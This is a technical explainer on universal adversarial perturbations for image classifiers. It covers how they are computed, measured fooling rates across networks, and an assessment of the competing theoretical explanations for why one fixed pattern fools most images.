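# Why a single image-agnostic perturbation can fool most inputs: curvature, semantic features and the limits of the explanations

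## What is a universal perturbation, and what has to be explained?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one faint, fixed pattern that changes an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. The attacker only has to add the pattern to an image's pixels, without knowing anything about the image or computing anything new for it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time, all deep neural networks, and that a person would barely notice the change to the photographs.

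Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that a tiny change tailored to one image can flip a classifier's label, as Akhtar and Mian recount in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). This requires only that the network have a weak spot near that image. A universal perturbation has to work on both a photograph of a dog and one of a cathedral, though the two share almost nothing at the level of pixels. Something about the weak spots must repeat from image to image, and the competing explanations differ over what it is.

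### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

An image classifier is a function from vectors to labels. The vector x lists the brightness of every pixel in each of three colour channels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, gives a vector with d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, each between 0 and 255, so the image is a single point in a space of that many dimensions. The standard test bed is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class k the network computes a score zₖ(x), the logit, and the label is the class with the highest logit:

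k̂(x) = argmaxₖ zₖ(x)

Another function then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the label depends only on the logits. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, each with one label, so changing the label of x requires moving x out of its region.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation v in two ways. The ℓ2 norm is its overall length, √(Σvᵢ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max|vᵢ|. A perturbation budget caps one or the other. The usual budget for universal perturbations is ℓ∞ = 10, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than 10 out of 255, though Moosavi-Dezfooli's group also used ℓ2 = 2,000. These budgets are not equivalent, because a pattern that changes every pixel value by 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about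 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. Both 2,000 and 3,900 are small compared with the ℓ2 norm of an average ImageNet image, which is around 50,000.

A per-image perturbation is one that an attacker computes separately for each input. The smallest is

r(x) = argminᵣ ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

The shortest path from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle. So r(x) points along the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at the boundary point nearest the image. Computing r(x) exactly is impractical for a deep network, and attackers approximate it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, sort the per-image methods by what they hold fixed. Some insist on a changed label and make the perturbation as short as they can. Others fix the budget and do as much damage as possible inside it. The best-known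 of these is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by ε, up or down, according to the sign of the gradient of the training loss:

ρ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The method needs only one gradient computation. Both approaches have a universal counterpart.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the label. The fooling rate, used for untargeted attacks, is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. The targeted success rate, used for targeted attacks, is the share of images that end up in the chosen class. The fooling rate is at least as large as the drop in accuracy on the same images, because it also counts images that go from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the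 right one. When a paper reports only accuracies, the drop therefore gives a lower bound on the fooling rate.

### The definition

Let μ be the distribution of natural images. A vector v is a universal perturbation if it satisfies two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P(k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The bound ξ limits the norm of v, and δ is the largest share of images that v may fail to fool. In the per-image case, every image x has some perturbation r that works on it. The universal case reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that a single v works on most x.

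The sign of v also matters. A weaker notion, the universal direction, requires only that either x + v or x − v be misclassified for most x, so the sign may depend on the image. The two notions can differ sharply, as in a linear classifier with two classes, where the label depends on whether w·x + b is positive. Adding v shifts this score by w·v, the same amount for every image. A long enough v along w moves every image of one class across the boundary, but moves every image of the other class further from it. So w is a universal direction for all images, but no single perturbation can fool the classifier on both classes. With 1,000 classes this restriction matters much less, because a vector that moves every image into a single class fools the classifier on all images except those already in that class.

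Universality also differs from transferability, although attackers want both. Akhtar and Mian call a perturbation universal if it works across images and transferable if it works on networks other than the one used to compute it.

### How to find one

The 2016 algorithm starts from v = 0 and adds many small steps, each computed for one image in a base set of K images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew this set from the network's training data.

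1. Take the next image xᵢ in the base set. If v already changes its label, leave v alone and go on to the following image.
2. Otherwise find the smallest additional step that carries xᵢ + v over the decision boundary: Δvᵢ = argminᵣ ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k̂(xᵢ).
3. Add Δvᵢ to v, then project the sum back to the budget by replacing it with the nearest vector that satisfies ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ. Under an ℓ2 budget this shrinks v to the permitted length. Under an ℓ∞ budget it cuts every entry off at ±ξ.
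4. After a full pass, compute the fooling rate on the base set. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ; if not, make another pass.

For step 2 the group used DeepFool, a method they had developed earlier. It treats the boundaries around the current point as flat, moves the point to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

Each step of this procedure serves one image rather than searching for a shared direction, and a later step or the projection can undo it. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. It succeeds anyway, which suggests that the steps for different images reinforce one another more than they cancel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also summed per-image perturbations over the base set and rescaled the total, but the result fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation did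 at comparable length. The check in step 1, which skips images that v already fools, therefore evidently matters.

Shafahi and colleagues replaced all this with ordinary gradient optimisation. Their method looks for the v within budget that maximises the average loss over the base set:

max (1/K) Σᵢ min{L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), β} subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

L is the network's training loss, and β caps the loss on each image. Without the cap, a perturbation could score well by making the network very wrong about one image while leaving the others untouched, because the loss on a single image has no upper limit. With the cap, a perturbation must fool many images to reach a high average. Each round takes a small random batch, computes the average gradient with respect to v, moves v along it and projects. A targeted attack instead minimises the average loss towards the chosen class t, (1/K) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v, t).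 *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes the same kind of attack, with projected gradient steps on the mean loss over random subsets of the data.

The gradient version ran 13 times faster than the 2016 algorithm and brought the accuracy of several ImageNet networks below 20%. A smaller experiment by Shafahi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, suggests that strong universal perturbations have visible structure. The classifier was right on 95.2% of clean images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, plain stochastic gradient steps produced a noisy-looking pattern that reduced accuracy to 42.6%. Three other optimisers each reduced it to 13 or 14%, and the patterns from those that normalise the gradient had well-defined geometric shapes and checkerboards, which can be seen once the contrast is turned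 up.

### What the 2016 experiments found

The original experiments covered six convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. The experiments used a base set of 10,000 ImageNet photographs (ten per class on average) and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. On 50,000 unseen photographs, the fooling rate was 93.7% for VGG-F (a fairly small network), 84.0% for ResNet-152 (which has 152 layers) and 77.8% for VGG-19, the lowest of the six. Rates on the base set were almost identical (85.4% for ResNet-152, for example), so the algorithm had not simply fitted the perturbation to those 10,000 photographs.

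Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with random vectors of the same length on CaffeNet, another early network. At an ℓ2 norm of 2000, their perturbation fooled 85% of images and the random vectors fooled 10%. They argued that if the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools a typical image. That length grows like √d · ‖r(x)‖₂ and is roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the length of the universal perturbation. They concluded that the boundaries have correlated orientations, and supported this with an analysis of the boundary normals.

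Their estimate also implies that the universal perturbation is something like forty times longer than the one a single image needs, since dividing 20,000 by √d, about 390, gives a typical r(x) of length 50 or so. The gap looks narrower in ℓ∞ terms. Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers use ε = 10 for universal perturbations on ImageNet, where ε = 2 is often enough to do considerable damage when each image gets its own perturbation. On either measure the universal perturbation is larger, and an explanation of the phenomenon should account for the size of the difference.

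The algorithm needed surprisingly little data. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen ones. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half had no example among those 500.

The perturbations also transferred to other networks. One computed on VGG-19 fooled between 53.6% and 73.5% of images on each of the five other networks. One computed on VGG-16 did slightly better, at 55.8% to 73.1%, while one computed on GoogLeNet fooled only 39% to 46%. Transfer rates between two networks could also differ by direction. VGG-19's perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 57.2% of images, but CaffeNet's fooled VGG-19 on 39.9%.

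To see which labels the fooled images received, the group drew a graph for GoogLeNet with the classes as nodes and an arrow from class i to class j whenever the perturbation changed the label of most images in class i to j. The graph consisted of separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all the arrows led to a single class, which the group called a dominant label. The attack was untargeted, so nobody had chosen these labels in advance. The group hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space but did not measure any region.

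Finally, a network can have more than one universal perturbation. Running the algorithm on the same base set in five different orders gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they are close to orthogonal. They are probably still related, because the five patterns look alike and a cosine near 0.1 would be far above chance. For two random vectors in 150,000 dimensions, it is typically about 0.003.

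### How vulnerable classifiers are now

Attacks have improved much since 2016, and the standard convolutional networks remain vulnerable to them. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the averaged loss but makes the problem harder. Before each update of v, the method slightly changes the network's weights and the batch of images to make the network more confident in the original labels, so v has to overcome that added confidence. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) uses no photographs. It feeds the network random noise and crops of the perturbation itself, then adjusts the perturbation to increase the activity in the network's layers. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet validation images for the 2016 results and the two newer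 methods, all at ℓ∞ = 10.

| Network | 2016, 10,000 images | 2025, 10,000 images | 2025, 500 images | 2025, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% | 85.7% |

In a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 algorithm with 500 images has a fooling rate of only 15.9% on GoogLeNet, about half the figure first reported. Whatever the cause of that discrepancy, a better optimiser reaches 88% with the same number of images, so the shortage of data was not the main obstacle.

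The evidence is patchier for newer architectures. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, is about as vulnerable as older ones. The image-free method of Lee and colleagues fools it 86.6% of the time. The same method fools DeiT3 only 9.5% of the time. DeiT3 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention. Lee and colleagues say the figure is low because the method was designed for convolutional networks, so it does not show that DeiT3 is immune. The perturbation they computed on DeiT3 fooled five older convolutional networks much more often, 43% of the time on average.

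Other attacks do fool transformers. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) ran an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines candidate patterns and needs no gradients, on GoogLeNet alone. The resulting pattern has a root-mean-square pixel change of about 7 out of 255. It cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% and that of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%, so the fooling rate on the transformer was at least 23%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell most, from 76.1% to 30.9%, even though the search didn't use that model.

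In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder task, a targeted attack with no access to the victim network or its training data. They optimised a perturbation on CLIP, a public model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, using photographs from which they had removed every ImageNet-1K class. Seven families of ImageNet classifiers labelled an average of 69.7% of the perturbed images "hen", the attackers' chosen class. The rate was 63.4% for ViT networks and 40.8% for Swin, another transformer design. However, the budget was much looser, at ℓ∞ = 32, where the pattern is largely visible. In the group's CIFAR-10 tests, halving the budget to 16 lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. Transformers are vulnerable, but these budgets and measures differ too much to show how they compare with convolutional networks under equal conditions.

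An explanation of universal perturbations has to account for these facts:

1. A single vector, with a length only a few per cent of an image's own, changes the label of most images. For ordinary convolutional classifiers the share is now above 90%.
2. Random noise of the same length leaves about nine labels in ten unchanged.
3. The vector is nevertheless many times longer than the smallest perturbation that would fool a typical image on its own.
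4. It works about as well on unseen images as on the base set, and a few hundred photographs, or none, are enough to find it.
5. It transfers to networks with other architectures, unevenly and not always equally well in both directions.
6. Untargeted universal perturbations send images to a few dominant labels that nobody selected, and an attacker who prefers another class can usually have it.
7. One network has many universal perturbations, nearly orthogonal to one another and yet similar in appearance.

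## Why do explanations of per-image adversarial examples not settle it?

Researchers had proposed several explanations of per-image adversarial examples before anyone found a universal perturbation, and they have proposed more since. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their 2021 survey that these explanations cannot easily be extended to a single perturbation that works across images. They all give a reason why most images x have some small perturbation r that fools the classifier. A few also imply that different images share an r, but only under conditions that a deep network does not necessarily meet.

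### Linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a dot product. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, and an attacker may change each of the n pixel values by at most ε. The score changes most when every change has the sign of the corresponding weight:

w · (ε sign(w)) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and m is their average. Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but the sum grows with n while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same attack works on deep networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train, and so the networks behave linearly enough. Replacing w with the gradient gives the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, this attack with ε = 0.25 made a network of piecewise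 linear units misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

A fixed vector can fool the earlier two-class linear classifier, sign(w·x + b) with labels +1 and −1, on only one class. For the positive class, the best such vector under this budget is −ε sign(w). It lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁, so it fools every image whose score lies between 0 and ε‖w‖₁. Images with negative scores need the opposite perturbation, +ε sign(w). The worst perturbation for an image with label y is therefore −yε sign(w), which depends on the image only through its label.

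Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on 3s and 7s. Their linear classifier got 1.6% of clean digits wrong and 99% of perturbed ones. The whole attack consists of two patterns, one the negative of the other, and either pattern alone could fool the classifier on only one of the digits, or about half the images. The distinction is easy to lose. For adversarial training (training on perturbed images), the paper prints the loss

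E ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

This is the loss when every image receives the same vector, −ε sign(w). That vector is the worst case for y = +1, but it makes images with y = −1 easier to classify. The worst-case loss for either label would be ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

With more classes, a fixed v still changes the gap between the scores of classes j and k by the same amount for every image, (wₖ − wⱼ)·v. How long v must be to raise one class above all the others depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation η usually cannot align with all the weight vectors.

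"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded, two years before the first universal perturbations, that perturbations generalise across clean examples because their direction matters more than the exact point they reach. It argued against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, in which case nothing would carry over from one image to the next. But its conclusion requires the gradient to point in roughly the same direction at different images. This holds in a linear model, where the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere. A deep network can be close to linear around both a picture of a dog and a picture of a cathedral and still have unrelated gradients at the two images.

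The paper also proposes a stronger hypothesis, that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. If the resemblance were nearly exact, different images would share adversarial directions, but the evidence for it is partial. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A more strongly non-linear model agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. These figures measure agreement between two models on the same image, but universality depends on how similar one model's gradients are across images.

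The linear explanation has problems even for single images. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score w·x grows with the number of pixels just as the perturbation's effect does, so the relative effect stays the same. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a different objection. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, but the paper finds that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, with more borders along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation, which goes a little far, since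 the slope may hardly change at a border.

### Nearby errors in high dimensions

A second group of explanations relies on concentration of measure. In some high-dimensional distributions, slightly expanding any region that holds a fair share of the probability makes it cover nearly the whole distribution. If a classifier is wrong on such a region, almost every input is close to an error. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, doubt that this fully explains adversarial examples for real images, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

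Even where the argument holds, it does not determine the direction of the nearby error. In an artificial example, points are drawn from a standard normal distribution in 150,528 dimensions, the size of a typical ImageNet input. Their distances from the origin cluster around 388, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A classifier gives one label to points nearer than 388 and another to points further away. More than 99% of the points lie within 2 units of the boundary, so nearly every point has a tiny perturbation that changes its label. That perturbation points directly towards or away from the origin. Two random points are almost at right angles as seen from the origin, so their perturbations are also almost at right angles to each other.

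The distribution and the classifier here look the same from every direction, so all vectors of a given length have the same fooling rate, and the best universal perturbation is no better than random noise of the same length. On CaffeNet, however, the 2016 universal perturbation fooled the network far more often than random noise did.

Real networks do have preferred directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe how the decision boundary is usually far from the image in a slice along two random directions, but very close in some other directions. Concentration of measure does not identify those directions or show that they are the same from image to image.

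### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is more specific about direction. Natural images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary between two classes must cross this sheet in the right place, but it can do so at almost any angle. If the angle is very small, the boundary stays close to the sheet, and a small step off the sheet is enough to cross the boundary.

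They worked this out for a flat boundary with unit normal c, where the signed distance of an image x from the boundary is d(x) = c·x + c₀. If the images do not vary along some direction z, and the normal starts perpendicular to z, tilting the boundary towards z by an angle θ multiplies every image's distance from it by cos θ and changes no labels. At 81 degrees, the distances have shrunk to about 16% of their original values. A little variation along z makes hardly any difference. With a variance of one millionth along z and 1 along the original normal, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels. A classifier can therefore become very fragile with almost no loss of accuracy.

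In this model, all images share a direction, the normal c. To give an image the opposite score, the attacker moves it from x to x − 2d(x)c, so the length and sign of the step depend on the image. Tilting the boundary shrinks all the distances to it together, so a short fixed vector along c can move a whole class across. The same vector pushes the other class farther from the boundary, as in the linear example.

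A network with 1,000 classes has many boundaries, and natural images vary very little along many directions, so each boundary could tilt along a different one. If training made all the boundaries tilt along the same few directions, tilting would explain universal perturbations fairly well, but the analysis of a single flat boundary gives no reason to expect that. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training removes the tilt. Their conjecture concerns how far a boundary tilts and doesn't settle whether different boundaries tilt the same way.

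Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, in which the decision boundary tilts to fit chance patterns in the training data. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues propose that a classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, and that some of these patterns are easy to disturb. Their definitions are for two classes, y = ±1. A feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

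E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is one that is useful but fails this second condition.

To test whether such features exist, the group perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class t, then relabelled the image as t. To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested that classifier on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

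On CIFAR-10, with targets chosen at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. In a harder variant, every image of a class received the same wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The perturbations must have contained information that predicts the true labels of new images, which accidents of the training data would not do.

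The theory could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. The group trained five architectures on the relabelled images from the harder variant. The original network's adversarial examples fooled an architecture more often if it had learned more from these images.

Perturbations towards one class must have something in common, or the new classifier would have had nothing to learn, but this may be a feature rather than a fixed pattern of pixel changes. For example, a feature might measure fine texture running parallel to an animal's outline. The pixel changes that strengthen it depend on where the outline is, so a pattern that works on one photograph would fall in the wrong places on the next. But if a feature measures a certain fine texture anywhere in the picture, one fixed pattern can strengthen it in every photograph. Both kinds of feature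 can be non-robust, and the theory doesn't establish which kind classifiers rely on.

The definition leaves the same gap. The minimum stands inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses a new δ for each image. For a universal perturbation, the attacker must choose one v first and then average over images, and min_v E[y f(x + v)] can be much larger than E[min_δ y f(x + δ)]. Take a linear feature f(x) = w·x with both classes equally common. Adding a fixed v gives

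E[y f(x + v)] = E[y f(x)] + E[y] w·v = E[y f(x)]

because E[y] = 0. No fixed vector changes the feature's usefulness at all, although per-image perturbations may destroy it. What v takes away in one class it gives back in the other.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found evidence that per-image perturbations often depend on their images. They fed VGG-19 a perturbation without any image and compared the logits with those for the image and perturbation together. Unlike for universal perturbations, the correlation for per-image perturbations was weak, much as it is for random noise, so a per-image perturbation had its effect only in combination with its own image.

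Ilyas and colleagues say that universal perturbations can be regarded as non-robust features. That is a fair reading, but it shows only that universal perturbations are compatible with the non-robust features explanation. Repeating the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations would test this more directly.

Not every adversarial example uses such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result and then looked for perturbations that exploit only the quirks of one trained network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes a real feature of the data, it should affect the copies too. Under small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations hardly affected the copies, while under larger budgets most perturbations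 did. Perturbations designed not to transfer were also fragile. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of those images to their original label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. A universal perturbation works across different images, and often across networks, so it probably acts on features of the data, but it is still unclear why one pattern should act on them in every image.

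### Features in superposition

A newer explanation looks inside the network. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may have to represent thousands of features, and it can do so by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. If the layer's activity is h = Σ aᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the unit direction for feature i and aᵢ its strength, then reading off feature j gives

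fⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features, and it usually stays small because a normal image activates few features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker slightly activates many features, each with the sign that pushes feature j in the desired direction, until the interference becomes large.

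Gorton and Lewis found that toy networks representing 100 features in 20 dimensions were more vulnerable when they had more superposition, and that adversarial training reduced both. Their evidence from ResNet-18 was less direct. Adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features in its last stage as clean images did, but they could not alter superposition in a real network to see whether its vulnerability changed.

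Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to the theory of non-robust features. He made 70 of the 100 toy features very faint to serve as the non-robust ones, and adversarial training removed exactly those 70. The attack was several times larger than any of the faint features, so this result is not very surprising.

For universal perturbations, the most relevant result is a theorem in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). They study a linear network that compresses the input to h = Wx and computes the score of class k as wₖ·h. The perturbation of a given ℓ2 length that most raises class k relative to class j is proportional to

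Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The image x does not appear in this formula, so all images of class j share one best perturbation towards class k. The attacks that the group computed in its toy networks closely matched this perturbation, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This per-image theory does imply shared directions, but a separate one for each pair of classes.

In a deep network, wₖ − wⱼ is still the same for all images, but it is a direction in the last layer, and the pixel changes that produce it depend on the image. So Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the gradient for each image in their tests on vision transformers. They compared the shifts that attacks caused in the scores of uninvolved classes with the shifts predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes through 2 dimensions and 0.16 when they allowed 10. They conclude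 that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

Neither group tested a universal perturbation. Gorton and Lewis list six facts about adversarial examples that superposition should explain, and universality is not among them. One of the six is that perturbations look like unstructured noise, which fits poorly with the shapes and checkerboards in strong universal perturbations.

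### What agreement across images requires

The per-image problem is the universal problem with a base set of one image, K = 1. A full theory of universal perturbations would therefore cover per-image ones as well, but a theory of the case K = 1 need not extend to larger K. The additional requirement is easy to write down if one treats the boundary near each image as flat. Let n(x) be the unit boundary normal, pointing from the image towards the boundary. Then v fools the classifier on x when

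v · n(x) > ‖r(x)‖₂

Per-image theories explain why the right-hand side is small. For a single perturbation to fool most images, the left-hand side must also be positive and large enough for most of them.

For CaffeNet, v has length 2,000 and a typical r(x) is about 50, so the cosine between v and n(x) has to exceed about 1/40. That is a weak alignment, but for a random vector the cosine is typically only about 1/390 in magnitude and has the wrong sign half the time.

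An attacker could reach 1/40 on a limited number of images even if their normals had nothing in common. Adding the perturbations for N images with mutually perpendicular normals gives a vector of length 50√N, which reaches 2,000 at N = 1,600. That vector would be useless on another image whose normal was perpendicular to all the others. But the 2016 base set was too large to fit in this way, and the perturbations also worked on unseen images. The normals must therefore have something in common, which the per-image theories do not identify for a deep network.

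## Do similar boundary directions near different images explain it?

The earliest explanation of universal perturbations is that the decision boundaries near different photographs face similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in their 2016 paper by comparing the normals to the boundaries near many images.

### Measuring the similarity

They computed r(x) for K images, scaled each one to length 1 and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix:

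N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(x_K)/‖r(x_K)‖₂ ]

The singular values of N show how many directions the normals effectively occupy. The first singular vector is the direction with the largest average squared cosine to the normals, and that average equals the square of its singular value divided by K. Each later singular vector is the best such direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, so all its normals are parallel, one singular value is √K and the rest are zero. If the normals were all perpendicular to one another, every singular value would be 1.

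On CaffeNet the singular values fell quickly, while those of random unit vectors fell slowly. The group concluded that most of the normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

To check that this subspace matters, they drew a random vector of ℓ2 norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. They added it to images that had not been used to compute the subspace, and it fooled nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the optimised perturbation. Because the vector was chosen at random within the subspace, its advantage over ordinary noise must come from the subspace itself. They attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm, which searches for a particularly good direction instead of picking a random one. That is plausible, but it assumes that the optimised perturbation also lies in the subspace.

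A shared subspace would also explain why a few hundred photographs are enough to compute a perturbation. The attacker needs enough images to find the common directions, but not an example of every class.

### The flat-boundary theorem

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea into a theorem. They assume that the boundary near each image is flat, or at least that any step reaching as far along the normal as r(x) does will change the label. The theorem concerns universal directions, so the sign may depend on the image:

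if |r(x)·v| ≥ ‖r(x)‖₂², then k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) or k̂(x − v) ≠ k̂(x)

For simplicity they set ‖r(x)‖₂ = 1 for every image, which means that all lengths are multiples of the distance to the boundary. Suppose the normals lie in a subspace S with m dimensions. Then for any δ there is a vector v with

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m)/δ

such that v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. Here e is the constant 2.718. If the normals lie only roughly in S, with projections onto it of length at least 1 − η, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η).

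The proof doesn't construct a clever v. It picks one at random:

1. Draw v uniformly from the vectors of length ρ in S.
2. For a given image, only the component of v along the normal matters. A random vector spreads its length evenly over the m dimensions, so this component typically has a size of about ρ/√m.
3. A standard inequality for random vectors shows that the component is smaller than δρ/√(e·m) with probability at most δ. If ρ = √(e·m)/δ, this threshold equals 1, the distance to the boundary. So v or −v fools any given image with probability at least 1 − δ.
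4. Averaged over all the images, a random v therefore fools a share of at least 1 − δ. Some v must do at least as well as the average.

If the normals were scattered over the whole image space, m would equal d, the number of pixel values. The theorem's vector is shorter than it would be in that case by a factor of √(d/m).

Multiclass linear classifiers meet the assumption exactly. If the logits are zₖ(x) = wₖ·x, the boundary between classes j and k has normal wⱼ − wₖ. With L classes, every such normal is a linear combination of the L − 1 differences w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, …, w_L − w₁. So m = L − 1, and the bound is √(e(L − 1))/δ. For ten classes and images of 150,528 pixel values, this is about 130 times smaller than the same formula gives for normals scattered over the whole space.

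### Is the theorem's vector short enough?

Take m = 100, the number of singular vectors in the CaffeNet experiment, and δ = 0.2, so that v or −v has to fool 80% of images. The bound is

√(2.718 × 100)/0.2 ≈ 82

times the distance to the boundary. With the distance of about 51 implied by the 2016 estimate, the bound is roughly 4,200. That is twice the norm with which the 2016 algorithm already fools 85% of CaffeNet's images, and with a fixed sign.

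A hundred dimensions may also be too few. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals of a deep network typically span more dimensions than there are classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and with m = 1,000 the bound rises to more than 13,000. They therefore call the flat model only a partial explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable.

They also tried random vectors on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network on fewer images than vectors of the same length from a subspace they had chosen for the boundary's curvature.

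However, the large bound alone is weak evidence against flat boundaries. It is an upper limit on the length needed, and it is high for two reasons.

The inequality in step 3 is loose. In 100 dimensions, the component of a random vector of length 2,000 along any fixed direction is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 200, so its magnitude exceeds 51 about 80% of the time. A length of about 2,000 is therefore enough to get the result that the theorem guarantees at a length of 4,200.

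The same calculation gives a rate very close to the measured 38%. With a fixed sign, the component has to exceed +51, which happens 40% of the time. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the calculation places every image at the same distance from the boundary. If that were true, noise from the whole image space would fool the classifier on almost no images, since the noise's component along a normal has a standard deviation of only about 5. It actually fools the classifier on 10% of images, presumably those unusually close to a boundary.

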